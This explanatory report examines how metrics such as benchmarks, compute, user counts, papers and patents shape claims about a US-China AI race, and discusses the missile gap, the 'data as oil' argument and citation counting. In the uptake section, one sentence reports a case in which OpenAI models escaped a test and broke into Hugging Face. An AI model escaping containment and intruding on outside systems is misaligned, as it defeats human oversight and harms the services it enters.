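# How Measures of National AI Standing Shape Perceptions of an AI Race

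## What an AI race is and what kinds of number are used to judge it

The AI race is a common name for the competition between countries, above all the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and journalists judge who is ahead by measures such as test scores and the number of users, scientific papers and chips. These measures often disagree, even on the same subject at about the same time. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), stated that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead. Less than three weeks after that survey appeared in April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) released its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro,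 the most capable Chinese model it had examined, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

People also measure things other than performance. CEPA, a think tank focused on European and American policy, answered the question of who is winning with "It depends on what you measure". It put the United States ahead on capability and capital, China on cost and industrial capacity, and Ukraine on battlefield use.

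The race narrative is the view that AI development is a contest that one country will win. Winning implies a strategic advantage, meaning a lasting gain in economic or military power over rivals, which is a larger claim than leading on some measure. A country can hold the best test score for a few months without gaining such an advantage.

### What there is to win

A race needs a finish line. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) remark that there is no GDP race because growth has no end state that one country reaches first. They identify the finish line in the case for racing as a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit "complete world domination". Proponents of racing expect this advantage to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every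 kind of thinking.

Their case rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. Measures of national standing are mainly relevant to the last assumption. A count of a rival's chips can show that it has the means to compete, but not that it wants to or that AGI would give anyone such an advantage.

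Amadori, Behrens and colleagues explain in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) why people who hold this view care so much about small leads. On this view, once AI systems do most AI research, the speed of progress depends on how good those systems are, so the leader's margin grows by itself and a lead of a few months could become permanent. Whether a gap is "closed" or "eight months" therefore matters enormously to people who believe this, and much less to those who expect AI to spread through the economy as electricity did.

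Others define victory in economic terms. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this kind of race to one for oil rather than one for nuclear weapons. David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Market share is the natural measure of that goal, whereas people judging a race to AGI look at chips and the best models. Countries other than the two great powers may have a different aim. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) argues in *The Great AI Game* that they can obtain AI good enough for their strategic needs without building the most advanced models at home.

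### Inputs, outputs and uptake

Input measures cover what goes into AI, such as chips, researchers and money. Output measures cover the papers, patents, models and test scores that come out. Uptake measures show how widely people and organisations use AI.

Compute, the processing capacity available to train and run AI models, draws the most attention of any input. In practice it means specialised chips in large data centres. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through these chips to set its parameters, the many numbers that determine its answers. Governments can withhold chips more easily than ideas. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, which require a government licence to sell or provide listed technology abroad, to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

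On the output side, a frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so models soon lose the label. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which each model receives a score. One of CAISI's benchmarks consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and another requires the model to rewrite a software tool in a different programming language.

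Nationality is hardest to assign in measures of uptake, because of open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download, change and run the model. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight. CEPA recounts a case from 2026 in which OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the main online library of AI models. The clean-up needed a capable model with relaxed safety limits, and the one that worked was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A count of which country builds the best models would not show that an American security team used a Chinese one.

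Each kind of measure can be a stock (what a country has at a given moment) or a flow (what it gains or loses over a period).

| Kind of measure | Example of a stock | Example of a flow |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Data centres in the country today | Private investment in AI during a year |
| Output | The score of the country's best model today | Papers published during a year |
| Uptake | People who currently use AI products | Revenue from AI products during a quarter |

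Two figures from the Stanford survey, as MeriTalk (2026) reported them, show the difference between a stock and a flow. The stock is the 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The flow is the country's private AI investment, which reached $285.9 billion in 2025. The count of data centres does not account for their size, and the investment figure leaves out government spending.

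A country can have the larger stock but be adding to it more slowly than its rival, so each can truthfully claim to lead on one measure. The distinction also matters for policy, because controls on chip exports slow the growth of China's stock but don't remove the chips it already owns. A count of that stock may therefore still look strong for some time after the controls start to take effect.

Even revenue figures need careful reading. Ostrovsky (2026), in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, quotes the historian Chris Miller's view that revenue is the best measure of AI deployment, since people pay for what they find useful. Ostrovsky compares Alibaba's cloud division, which had annualised revenue of $22 billion in September 2025, with OpenAI, which passed $20 billion two months later. Alibaba's figure covers all its web services, not only AI, so it gives only an upper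 limit on what the company earns from AI. Few Chinese developers publish revenue at all. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, thinks the United States leads on most metrics, but told Ostrovsky that the best metrics are numbers we don't have.

Different measures of output can also put different countries ahead. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the United States produces more top models and higher-impact patents, while China leads in the number of publications, citations and patents.

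### The missile gap

Americans have misjudged a rival based on a number before. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, many American politicians and journalists believed that the Soviets were also pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, and they called the supposed shortfall the missile gap. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, the US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to field 100 of these missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or at the latest in 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers able to fire at the United States. The United States had more intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union.

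The 1958 figure described what Soviet industry could do, but in the public argument people treated it as a prediction of what Soviet leaders would do. Readers can easily make the same mistake with AI by taking a count of researchers or power stations, which measures capacity, as a sign of intent.

The missile dispute ended because missiles are large enough to photograph, but a satellite photograph cannot settle how capable an unreleased AI model is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. They worry that two governments could judge the balance differently and each enter a crisis expecting to win.

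CAISI is the nearest thing today to the missile estimators. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and its parent agency, the US standards agency NIST, also tasks it with assessing the state of international AI competition. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its effort to secure American leadership in AI, so the people measuring the gap work for one of the competitors. This does not prove bias, and CAISI chose its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, but it is a reason to want measurements from elsewhere.

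### Whether there is a race at all

Talk of an AI race spread in 2017, when Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives by April 2019.

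In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early distinction between the rhetoric of an AI race and the race itself, and asked what harm each could do. The harms they listed were corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. They also wrote that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced ambitions.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, later took a harder line. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that American companies are racing, while China's strategy puts long-term development first. Arbel and Tokson add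 in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the race is not worth running. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious and call it "far from clear" that a race is under way. They see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China.

In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks review the literature and find that the narrative comes largely from securitisation, meaning that officials and commentators treat AI primarily as a matter of national security. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo writes that American worry shifted in 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of AI in general to China in particular. The US export controls of October 2022 followed.

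Transformer's article puts more weight on commercial interest. It recounts that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to run safety tests on powerful models before release. Its opponents argued on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would let China take the lead. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the ban's backers said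 the United States would otherwise lose to China.

None of this shows that the rivalry is imaginary, since people with a stake in saying it exists can still be right. There are also fewer independent critics than it seems, because the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh for the same point.

Abiri argues that even if the race is real, dropping safety rules would not help to win it. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so he expects that any lead gained by deregulating would soon disappear. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, drew the opposite lesson from China's rapid advance and took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". A shrinking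 gap can support either conclusion, depending on whether the reader thinks a lead can last.

Those who see a real contest can point to Chinese documents and statements. The State Council's 2017 plan sets a goal of world leadership in AI. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, includes a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first.

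The sceptics read the same documents differently. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI across industries, economic growth and the country's demographic problems. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, as a state-led push for AGI would require. On this reading, the phrase in the Five-Year Plan is a hedge.

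The documents support the sceptics on one point. They show a state that wants to lead in AI and profit from it, but not one rushing to build superintelligence. China's spending is weaker evidence. Chinese developers invest a fraction of what American ones do, but they have worked under chip controls since 2022, and DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that chips were the problem and money never had been. It is therefore hard to tell from spending alone whether a country does not want more chips or cannot buy them.

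This uncertainty about intent matters because it may affect whether racing makes sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other 0, and if both race, each gets 2. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong, because racing brings catastrophic risks even to the winner. In their view, racing may make sense only against a rival who is certain to race, and China's conduct does not justify that certainty.

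If they are right, the decision depends largely on what each side believes about the other, and a number that makes a rival look closer can change that belief without any change in the rival. Acting on the belief can then make it true. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, and Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect already under way, in which American controls and Chinese retaliation each lead to more of the other. On a smaller scale, Transformer reports a complaint from a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its action plan, titled "Winning the Race". The participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules at home.

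## User numbers and the claim that China's data would decide the race

In 2017 China had more than 750 million internet users, more than twice the population of the United States. Asia Times (2017) listed them among the country's assets in a global AI arms race, alongside its engineers. The number became a measure of AI power because AI systems at the time learned from examples. A system that recognised faces or recommended purchases usually made fewer mistakes the more examples it had, and people who shop, pay and travel by phone produce such examples all day. A count of internet users measures uptake, but commentators took it to show how much data a country's AI companies had.

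In July 2017 The Economist published *The algorithm kingdom*, an article on China's chances in AI with a section headed "The Saudi Arabia of data". The magazine argued that China's nearly 1.4 billion people generated more data than almost all other nations combined, so there would be enough cases of even a rare disease to train an algorithm. It added that because Chinese characters are slow to type, people are more likely to use voice input, which gives Chinese firms more recorded speech to learn from.

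Five days later China's State Council released its national AI plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), produced in English by a group of specialists on Chinese policy, shows that the council counted "massive data resources", huge demand for applications and an open market as part of China's "unique advantage". In the next paragraph the council admitted that China still lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips.

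The idea's best-known advocate was Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent investor in Chinese technology and former head of Google China. In December 2017 he published a paper with Paul Triolo, one of the translators of the State Council's plan. According to Axios' *New paper* (2017), they reported that people in China paid for goods by phone 50 times as much as Americans did, ordered food by phone 10 times as much and used shared bicycles 300 times as much. They called this advantage "insurmountable by other countries" and argued that a very good scientist with plenty of data would beat a brilliant one with little.

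In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Lee wrote that if data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia. He repeated the comparison at a forum that September. Gao and Wu (2018) reported in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* that he expected China to be on an equal footing with the United States in AI technology within five years. He also said that AI was not a zero-sum game, but that remark spread less widely than the one about oil.

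### From users to national power

The argument is that people who live much of their lives through a phone produce detailed records, which companies, and in China the government too, collect with few legal limits. Engineers train AI systems on these records, and the products improve. Better products attract more users, who produce more records, so whoever starts with the most users keeps pulling further ahead. Advocates then extended the argument to countries, claiming that because China has the most users, Chinese companies will build the best AI and China will gain the economic and political power that comes with it.

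The cycle is plausible within one company, because more searches give a search engine more data about which results people want. The argument is much weaker for countries. Tencent's payment records do not help Baidu's search engine unless the two firms share them, and American companies collect records from billions of people outside America.

The argument nevertheless reached American policy largely intact. The Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and a co-author, warned that China was on course to overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. It too compared China to Saudi Arabia, and much of its evidence consisted of user counts. WeChat Pay, Tencent's payment service, had 900 million Chinese users, against 22 million Americans on Apple Pay. The Chinese speech company iFlytek had 700 million users, against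 375 million for Apple's Siri.

Some of these numbers were less precise than they seemed. Lee and Triolo's ratio of 50 to 1 was for how often people paid by phone, while Allison and his co-author gave the same ratio for the amount spent. Neither ratio includes Americans' credit card payments, which also leave a digital record.

The policy most at stake was privacy law. Schneier on Security's *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019) set out the conventional story, in which the United States holds itself back by protecting its citizens' privacy while China's surveillance state collects data without restraint. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, traces American businesses' use of that story from Mark Zuckerberg's warnings to the Senate in 2018 to September 2022, when a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a proposed federal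 privacy law could hurt American companies in a "global race with China". Congress never passed that bill, though this doesn't show that the argument about China stopped it.

Officials were more divided. EPIC's *Report Raises New Concerns About Privacy Safeguards for US AI Deployment* (2019) noted that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that advised Congress, had criticised the European Union's "privacy-first approach" to AI in November 2019. But the commission also thought that people might be overstating the benefits of a larger pool of data, and that China's pool mainly helped it to understand Chinese consumers. Two years later, an article from CNAS (2021) argued that Beijing could hobble its rivals by locking down the data of 1.4 billion people while absorbing data from abroad. But it favoured a different policy on privacy, faulting Washington for failing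 to protect Americans' privacy, among other things.

The premise that nobody in China cares about data privacy was also doubtful. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher on Chinese AI at Oxford University, told Fortune (2019) that Westerners confuse privacy from the government with privacy from companies. Chinese consumers worried about firms that were careless with their data. The AI Now Institute points to a growing body of Chinese data protection law.

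### What the critics counted

Ding (2018) had already tested the data argument with numbers in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which scored the two countries on four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he took one or more measures and calculated each country's percentage of the world total. He then averaged the four scores into an AI Potential Index.

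| Driver | What Ding counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them; funding for start-ups | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

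China led the United States only on data and scored about half as much overall. Ding then asked how heavily data would have to count for the two countries to tie, because some people thought it outweighed everything else. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, called data the "primary means of production". China's other three scores add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6. If data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers, the countries tie when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6, which makes *w* about 5.2. Ding gave a more cautious figure of over four times.

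Ding acknowledged that the index is rough. He weighted the drivers equally because experts did not agree on their importance. He also wanted to compare the two countries' shares of the world's data, but he found no American figure and used mobile phone users instead. China's 20 percent share of those users is close to its share of the world's population, so the data score effectively measures population. That choice favours the argument that China's data gives it an advantage, but China still scored far behind the United States. Ding told Axios that some of the rhetoric about China's AI advances had been overblown.

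Matt Sheehan made a different kind of objection in *Much Ado About Data* (2019), published by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. He compared data to labour, noting that a country with many workers does not automatically have a productive economy. He also split China's supposed data advantage into five dimensions.

User counts are supposed to measure quantity, but Sheehan thought China's population was misleading even there. WeChat had 1.1 billion users, nearly all of them Chinese, while Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world. China led on depth, meaning how many sides of a person's life the records cover, because people in Chinese cities did so much through their phones. The United States led on quality, meaning accurate records in a form that computers can read. In Sheehan's example, medical diagnoses can train an AI doctor if they are in a consistent database, but not if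 they are on thousands of handwritten slips. The United States also led on diversity, which matters because an algorithm trained on a billion Chinese faces may struggle in Ethiopia or Norway. China led on access to data from public spaces because of its cameras, although many of them did not use AI.

The South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* summarized this as each country leading on two dimensions, with a tie on quantity. Sheehan called his own assessment "relatively subjective", and he measured few of the five dimensions. The assessment is useful because it shows that the number of users bears on only one of the five and does not settle even that one. In the same article, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy at New America, said that the myth of a Chinese data advantage was helping the case against privacy law in the United States.

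The military version of the argument was the weakest. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, asked whether China's access to commercial data would speed up its development of AI weapons, and judged it unlikely to give China an advantage in military operations. Military data is specific to its environment, so a model trained on shoppers' behaviour is of little use to a system that must find ships at sea. CSET thought that the country ahead in any one application would be the one that first had clean, labelled data ready for training, whatever the total volume. Jason Matheny, who was CSET's director and a member of the national security commission, said that data is not "a general-purpose resource".

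The advocates had a case where the data matched the task. Chinese teams took the top five places in an international facial recognition competition in 2018, and the government gave the country's four leading firms in the field access to its database of more than 1.4 billion citizens' photographs. Matheny's remark fits this success well, because photographs of faces made Chinese companies good at recognising them.

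### Language models and the open web

Lee's five years ended in September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then attention had moved to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which needed a different kind of data. A developer trains one by having it repeatedly predict the next word in a huge body of text and adjusting its parameters after each error. The right answer is the word that actually comes next, so nobody has to label the text. Most of the text came from public writing on the web, including reference works, news and forums, and records of bicycle rides and noodle orders were of almost no use.

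China had a fifth of the world's mobile phone users but no lead in public text. Hot Air's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025), a critical article on an American commentary site, reports that Chinese makes up 5.2 percent of Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages, while English makes up 43.2 percent. For the whole web in March 2025, it gives 1.1 percent for Chinese and about 49 percent for English.

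This did not put Chinese developers as far behind as those percentages suggest. Common Crawl is open to everyone, so a team in Hangzhou can train on the English pages as easily as a team in San Francisco. The comparison with oil fails here because any number of people can use the same text at once, unlike a barrel of oil. Public text was therefore a poor basis for a national advantage on either side, and the difference between developers was their means to process it. In 2019, Sheehan had warned that methods needing less data from users could make data less important and raise the value of advanced semiconductors and research talent. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from simulated games. The change came by another route but had the consequence he described. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder complained about a shortage of chips.

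Some commentators made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much censorship would hold China back. In May 2023 the economist Stephen Roach (2023) argued that language models benefit from the free flow of ideas. He thought this created a dilemma for China's leaders, who had assumed that abundant data and weak privacy protection gave them a structural advantage. Censorship may well have costs, but it has not kept Chinese companies from building models within months of the best American ones. Lee's forecast has therefore held up better than his reason for it. Chinese models did come close to American ones, but some years later than he expected and without the help of the payment and delivery records he had based it on.

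Allison and his co-author had written that their forecast depended on what kind of decade the 2020s turned out to be. China would have the advantage in a decade of applying known methods, because application rewards having more good data, while the United States would have it in a decade of breakthroughs like deep learning. Language models were such a breakthrough. Companies and governments are now trying to apply them, which has brought user counts back into the argument in a new role.

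### Counting the users of AI

In 2017 commentators treated the number of users in a country as a measure of how much data its people produced. Today they treat the number of people who use AI products mainly as a sign of how widely a country has adopted AI, though developers can still learn from conversations with their chatbots.

Which country ranks higher depends first on whether one compares total users or users per person. By Ding's figures, China had 1.4 billion mobile phone users in 2016 and the United States had 416.7 million. Relative to population, the United States was ahead, with about 129 users per 100 people compared with about 100 in China. The American rate is above 100 because the World Bank data Ding used count subscriptions, so someone with a work phone and a private one counts as two users.

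China's total number of AI users likewise reflects the size of its population more than its enthusiasm for AI. China has about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 340 million, so China has more users whenever its adoption rate is more than about a quarter of the American rate. If half of all Americans used AI, China would match their 170 million users with about 12 percent of its population. If a quarter of Chinese people used it, they would outnumber the entire population of the United States, although their adoption rate would be only half the American one.

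Measuring users as a share of population has the opposite bias, because small, rich countries can lead the table with few users. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 estimated that generative AI, meaning tools that produce text, images or code, had spread to more than half of the world's population within three years. It ranked the United States well below several Asian markets in adoption, even though the country produces more top models than any other.

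The count also depends on who does the counting:

- Surveys ask people whether they use AI. The result changes with the question, since many more people have tried a chatbot at least once than have used one in the past week. It also changes with the denominator. When China had 800 million internet users, 400 million users of a product would have been half of the people online but less than 30 percent of the population. People may also not notice the AI inside a search engine or a photo app.
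- Companies report active users, usually over a week or a month. They count accounts or devices, which are not quite people, and each company chooses its own definition. Adding up the figures for several chatbots counts anyone who uses two of them twice.
- Telemetry is the record of activity that software sends back to its maker. It does not rely on memory, but it covers only the products and devices that the maker can see. An American software company sees little of what people do in Chinese apps and has to estimate the rest, and a Chinese company has the same trouble with American ones.

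A ranking that uses one of these methods for China and another for the United States may therefore reflect differences in method more than differences between the countries. Domestic counts also leave out people abroad who use a country's models. Downloads of a single app, such as DeepSeek's in early 2025, show only that people were interested enough to install it.

Even a perfect count of weekly users would be a poor measure of how much a country uses AI in production. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week counts the same as an engineer who has AI agents writing code all day. A factory that uses AI to inspect thousands of products may add no users to the total. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that China lags in spreading AI through its productive processes, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills.

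The two countries' experience before chatbots supports that distinction. When China had 900 million people paying by WeChat, Sheehan found that American hospitals, companies and government offices had an "enormous head start" in digitising their records, because their Chinese counterparts had invested less in business software. Counts of people paying by phone would not have shown this lead. Allison and his co-author thought that China would win on data, but they also expected the United States to keep its lead in business software for another decade.

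## Papers and patents, and the 2019 forecast that China would overtake the United States

Research papers are a more direct sign of a country's strength in AI than counts of phone users, because they record what its scientists have found. In March 2019, Cady and Etzioni, two researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, published *China May Overtake US in AI Research*. Using more than two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018, they forecast that China would pass the United States in the most-cited half of papers in 2019, the most-cited tenth in 2020 and the most-cited hundredth by 2025.

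China passed the United States in total AI papers in 2006, eleven years before Beijing announced its national AI plan. Some people dismissed much of that work as minor, so Cady and Etzioni ranked each year's papers by citations and checked which countries the top papers came from. The American share of the top tenth fell from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, while China's rose to 26.5 percent. Cady and Etzioni then fitted a straight line to each country's share over the last five years and extended the two lines until they crossed.

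A straight line assumes that the trend of those five years will continue at the same pace. The most recent point on each line was also the least reliable, because Cady and Etzioni used a database snapshot from February 2019. By then, a paper from January 2018 had had about a year to collect citations, while one from December 2018 had had only about two months.

Cady and Etzioni assigned papers to countries by a rule of thumb. An institution counted as American if its website ended in .com or .edu, and as Chinese if the site ended in .cn or .hk or its name contained a word such as "China" or "Beijing". This made Alibaba American, while American government laboratories and the Allen Institute itself, whose address ends in .org, belonged to neither country. Cady and Etzioni thought that counting Chinese companies like Alibaba as American made little difference, since fewer than 2 percent of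 Chinese papers had an author at a .com address.

The forecast was about papers and was conditional on current trends continuing. Accounts of it soon left out both details. The Star (2019) ran a news agency's story under a headline in which China "is overtaking United States in artificial intelligence". Later that year, The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* presented the forecast as an "authoritative assessment" that China "will overtake" the United States, and as evidence that China was preparing a "generational advantage".

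### What later counts found

The forecast date for the most-cited half of papers was probably right, though it is the hardest to check because later researchers mostly studied more highly cited papers. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found that China's output of papers in the most-cited 5 percent rose from half of the American figure in 2010 to parity in 2019. China was also ahead in total papers, so it was very likely ahead in the top half too.

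Counts of highly cited papers disagree about when China overtook the United States. According to KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality*, China passed the United States in most-cited AI papers in 2019 and had 7,401 of them in 2021, about 70 percent more than the United States. But in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, 36 percent of the most-cited tenth of articles had American authors and 31 percent had Chinese authors. Pooling six years obscures a change partway through, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since a Chinese lead of 70 percent in the later years should have outweighed an American lead in the earlier ones. The rest presumably comes from which papers each group counted.

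China reached the last milestone three years early. Shukla (2023), in *China publishes 1% more of most-cited scientific papers on AI than others*, reported that Chinese papers outnumbered American ones by two to one in the top 1 percent in 2022. The United States kept its lead only among the very most-cited papers. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, roughly the top 0.04 percent in 2024. American institutions contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's number rose from 33 to 41.

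Even that lead may depend on whether Hong Kong counts as part of China. Cady and Etzioni included it, but Stanford HAI lists it separately, with 15 of the top 100 papers in 2024. If at least six of those 15 had no co-author in mainland China, then China and Hong Kong together were already ahead of the United States.

### How to count a country's papers

The number of AI papers depends on which papers are classed as AI. Stanford HAI uses software to match computer science papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, against a list of 15,000 topics, which gives about 258,000 AI publications for 2024. The research data company Digital Science counted 60,000 for the same year, according to UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers only papers from 13 leading conferences,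 a total of 106,622 from 2000 to 2024.

The choice of which papers to count can change which country appears to lead. CSET found the United States and China level in highly cited papers in 2019, but at 13 top AI conferences that year the United States had 51 percent of publications and China 31 percent. Language also affects the count. Stanford HAI counts only English-language publications, and the Emerging Technology Observatory leaves out articles published solely in Chinese, while Cady and Etzioni attributed any paper written in Simplified Chinese to China.

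The next decision is how to credit papers that have authors in more than one country. In whole counting, each country gets one full credit for any paper with at least one author there. In fractional counting, the countries split a single credit in proportion to their number of authors. Suppose that, of ten papers, four have only Chinese authors, three have only American authors, and three each have one Chinese and three American authors.

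| Papers | Whole: China | Whole: US | Fractional: China | Fractional: US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by Chinese authors only | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 by American authors only | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 joint papers | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Share of the 10 papers | 70% | 60% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

China leads under whole counting, and the United States leads under fractional counting. The whole-count shares add up to 130 percent because each joint paper is counted twice. Stanford HAI uses whole counting but divides by the total number of credits, so its shares add up to 100 percent. On the ten papers, its method would give China 7 of 13 credits, or 54 percent.

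Cady and Etzioni, who also used whole counting, found that only about 5.5 percent of each country's AI papers were joint work with the other. CSET put the joint share of highly cited papers at 24 percent for both countries in 2019, so the counting rule matters more for these papers, which are the ones people care most about. Poleg warns in *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* that, under either rule, "Chinese" refers to where an author works. A Chinese citizen at Stanford counts for the United States, which also affects estimates of national talent based on conference papers.

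Another difficulty with citations is that they take time to accumulate. Poleg waits three years before judging how well cited a paper is, so his chart, which puts China ahead, stops at 2022. Stanford HAI doesn't wait, so its lists change as new citations arrive. The United States had 59 of the top 100 papers of 2022 in its 2025 edition and 58 in its 2026 edition.

The other difficulty is that researchers tend to cite their compatriots. CSET found that highly cited Chinese publications received 35 percent of their citations from outside China, and that American ones received a larger share from abroad. Domestic citations can still reflect real use, as when an engineer in Shanghai builds on a paper from Beijing. But if Chinese authors favour Chinese work, adding more Chinese authors raises the citation counts of Chinese papers even if the papers are no better.

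### China's share in the Stanford surveys

The most often quoted figures come from Stanford HAI's AI Index, and its two latest editions show how much a share can change for reasons unrelated to research. The 2023 figures below come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and the 2024 figures from the 2026 edition.

| Measure | China, 2023 | China, 2024 | United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
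| AI publications | 23.2% | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| AI publications whose country is known | 29.2% | 29.2% | 12.0% |
| Citations of AI publications | 22.6% | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| The 100 most-cited publications | 34 | 41 | 46 |
| AI patents granted | 69.7% | 74.2% | 12.1% |

China's share is the same in 2023 and 2024 if publications with no country in the catalogue are left out, as in the second row. The first row includes them and shows a drop of more than five points, because they rose from 20.7 percent of publications in 2023 to 39.3 percent in 2024. Stanford HAI attributes this rise to changes in the catalogue's records. Leaving out the unlabelled publications assumes that they come from the same mix of countries as the rest, which nobody can check without labelling them.

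Old figures also circulate as new ones. When the 2026 AI Index came out, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) credited China with 69.7 percent of patents and 23.2 percent of publications. Both numbers came from the previous edition. The article also called the patents "filings", although Stanford HAI counts only granted patents.

Journalists chose different numbers from the same survey. Xinhua headlined its article *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) wrote in an American magazine that China had "taken a bite out of" the American lead, and listed patents and publications beside the shrinking gap between the two countries' models.

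### What patents add

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, but only in places whose patent offices have granted it. China's share of AI patents rose from under 20 percent in 2015 to almost three quarters in 2024, a steeper rise than in papers. Patent offices worldwide granted about 131,000 AI patents in 2024.

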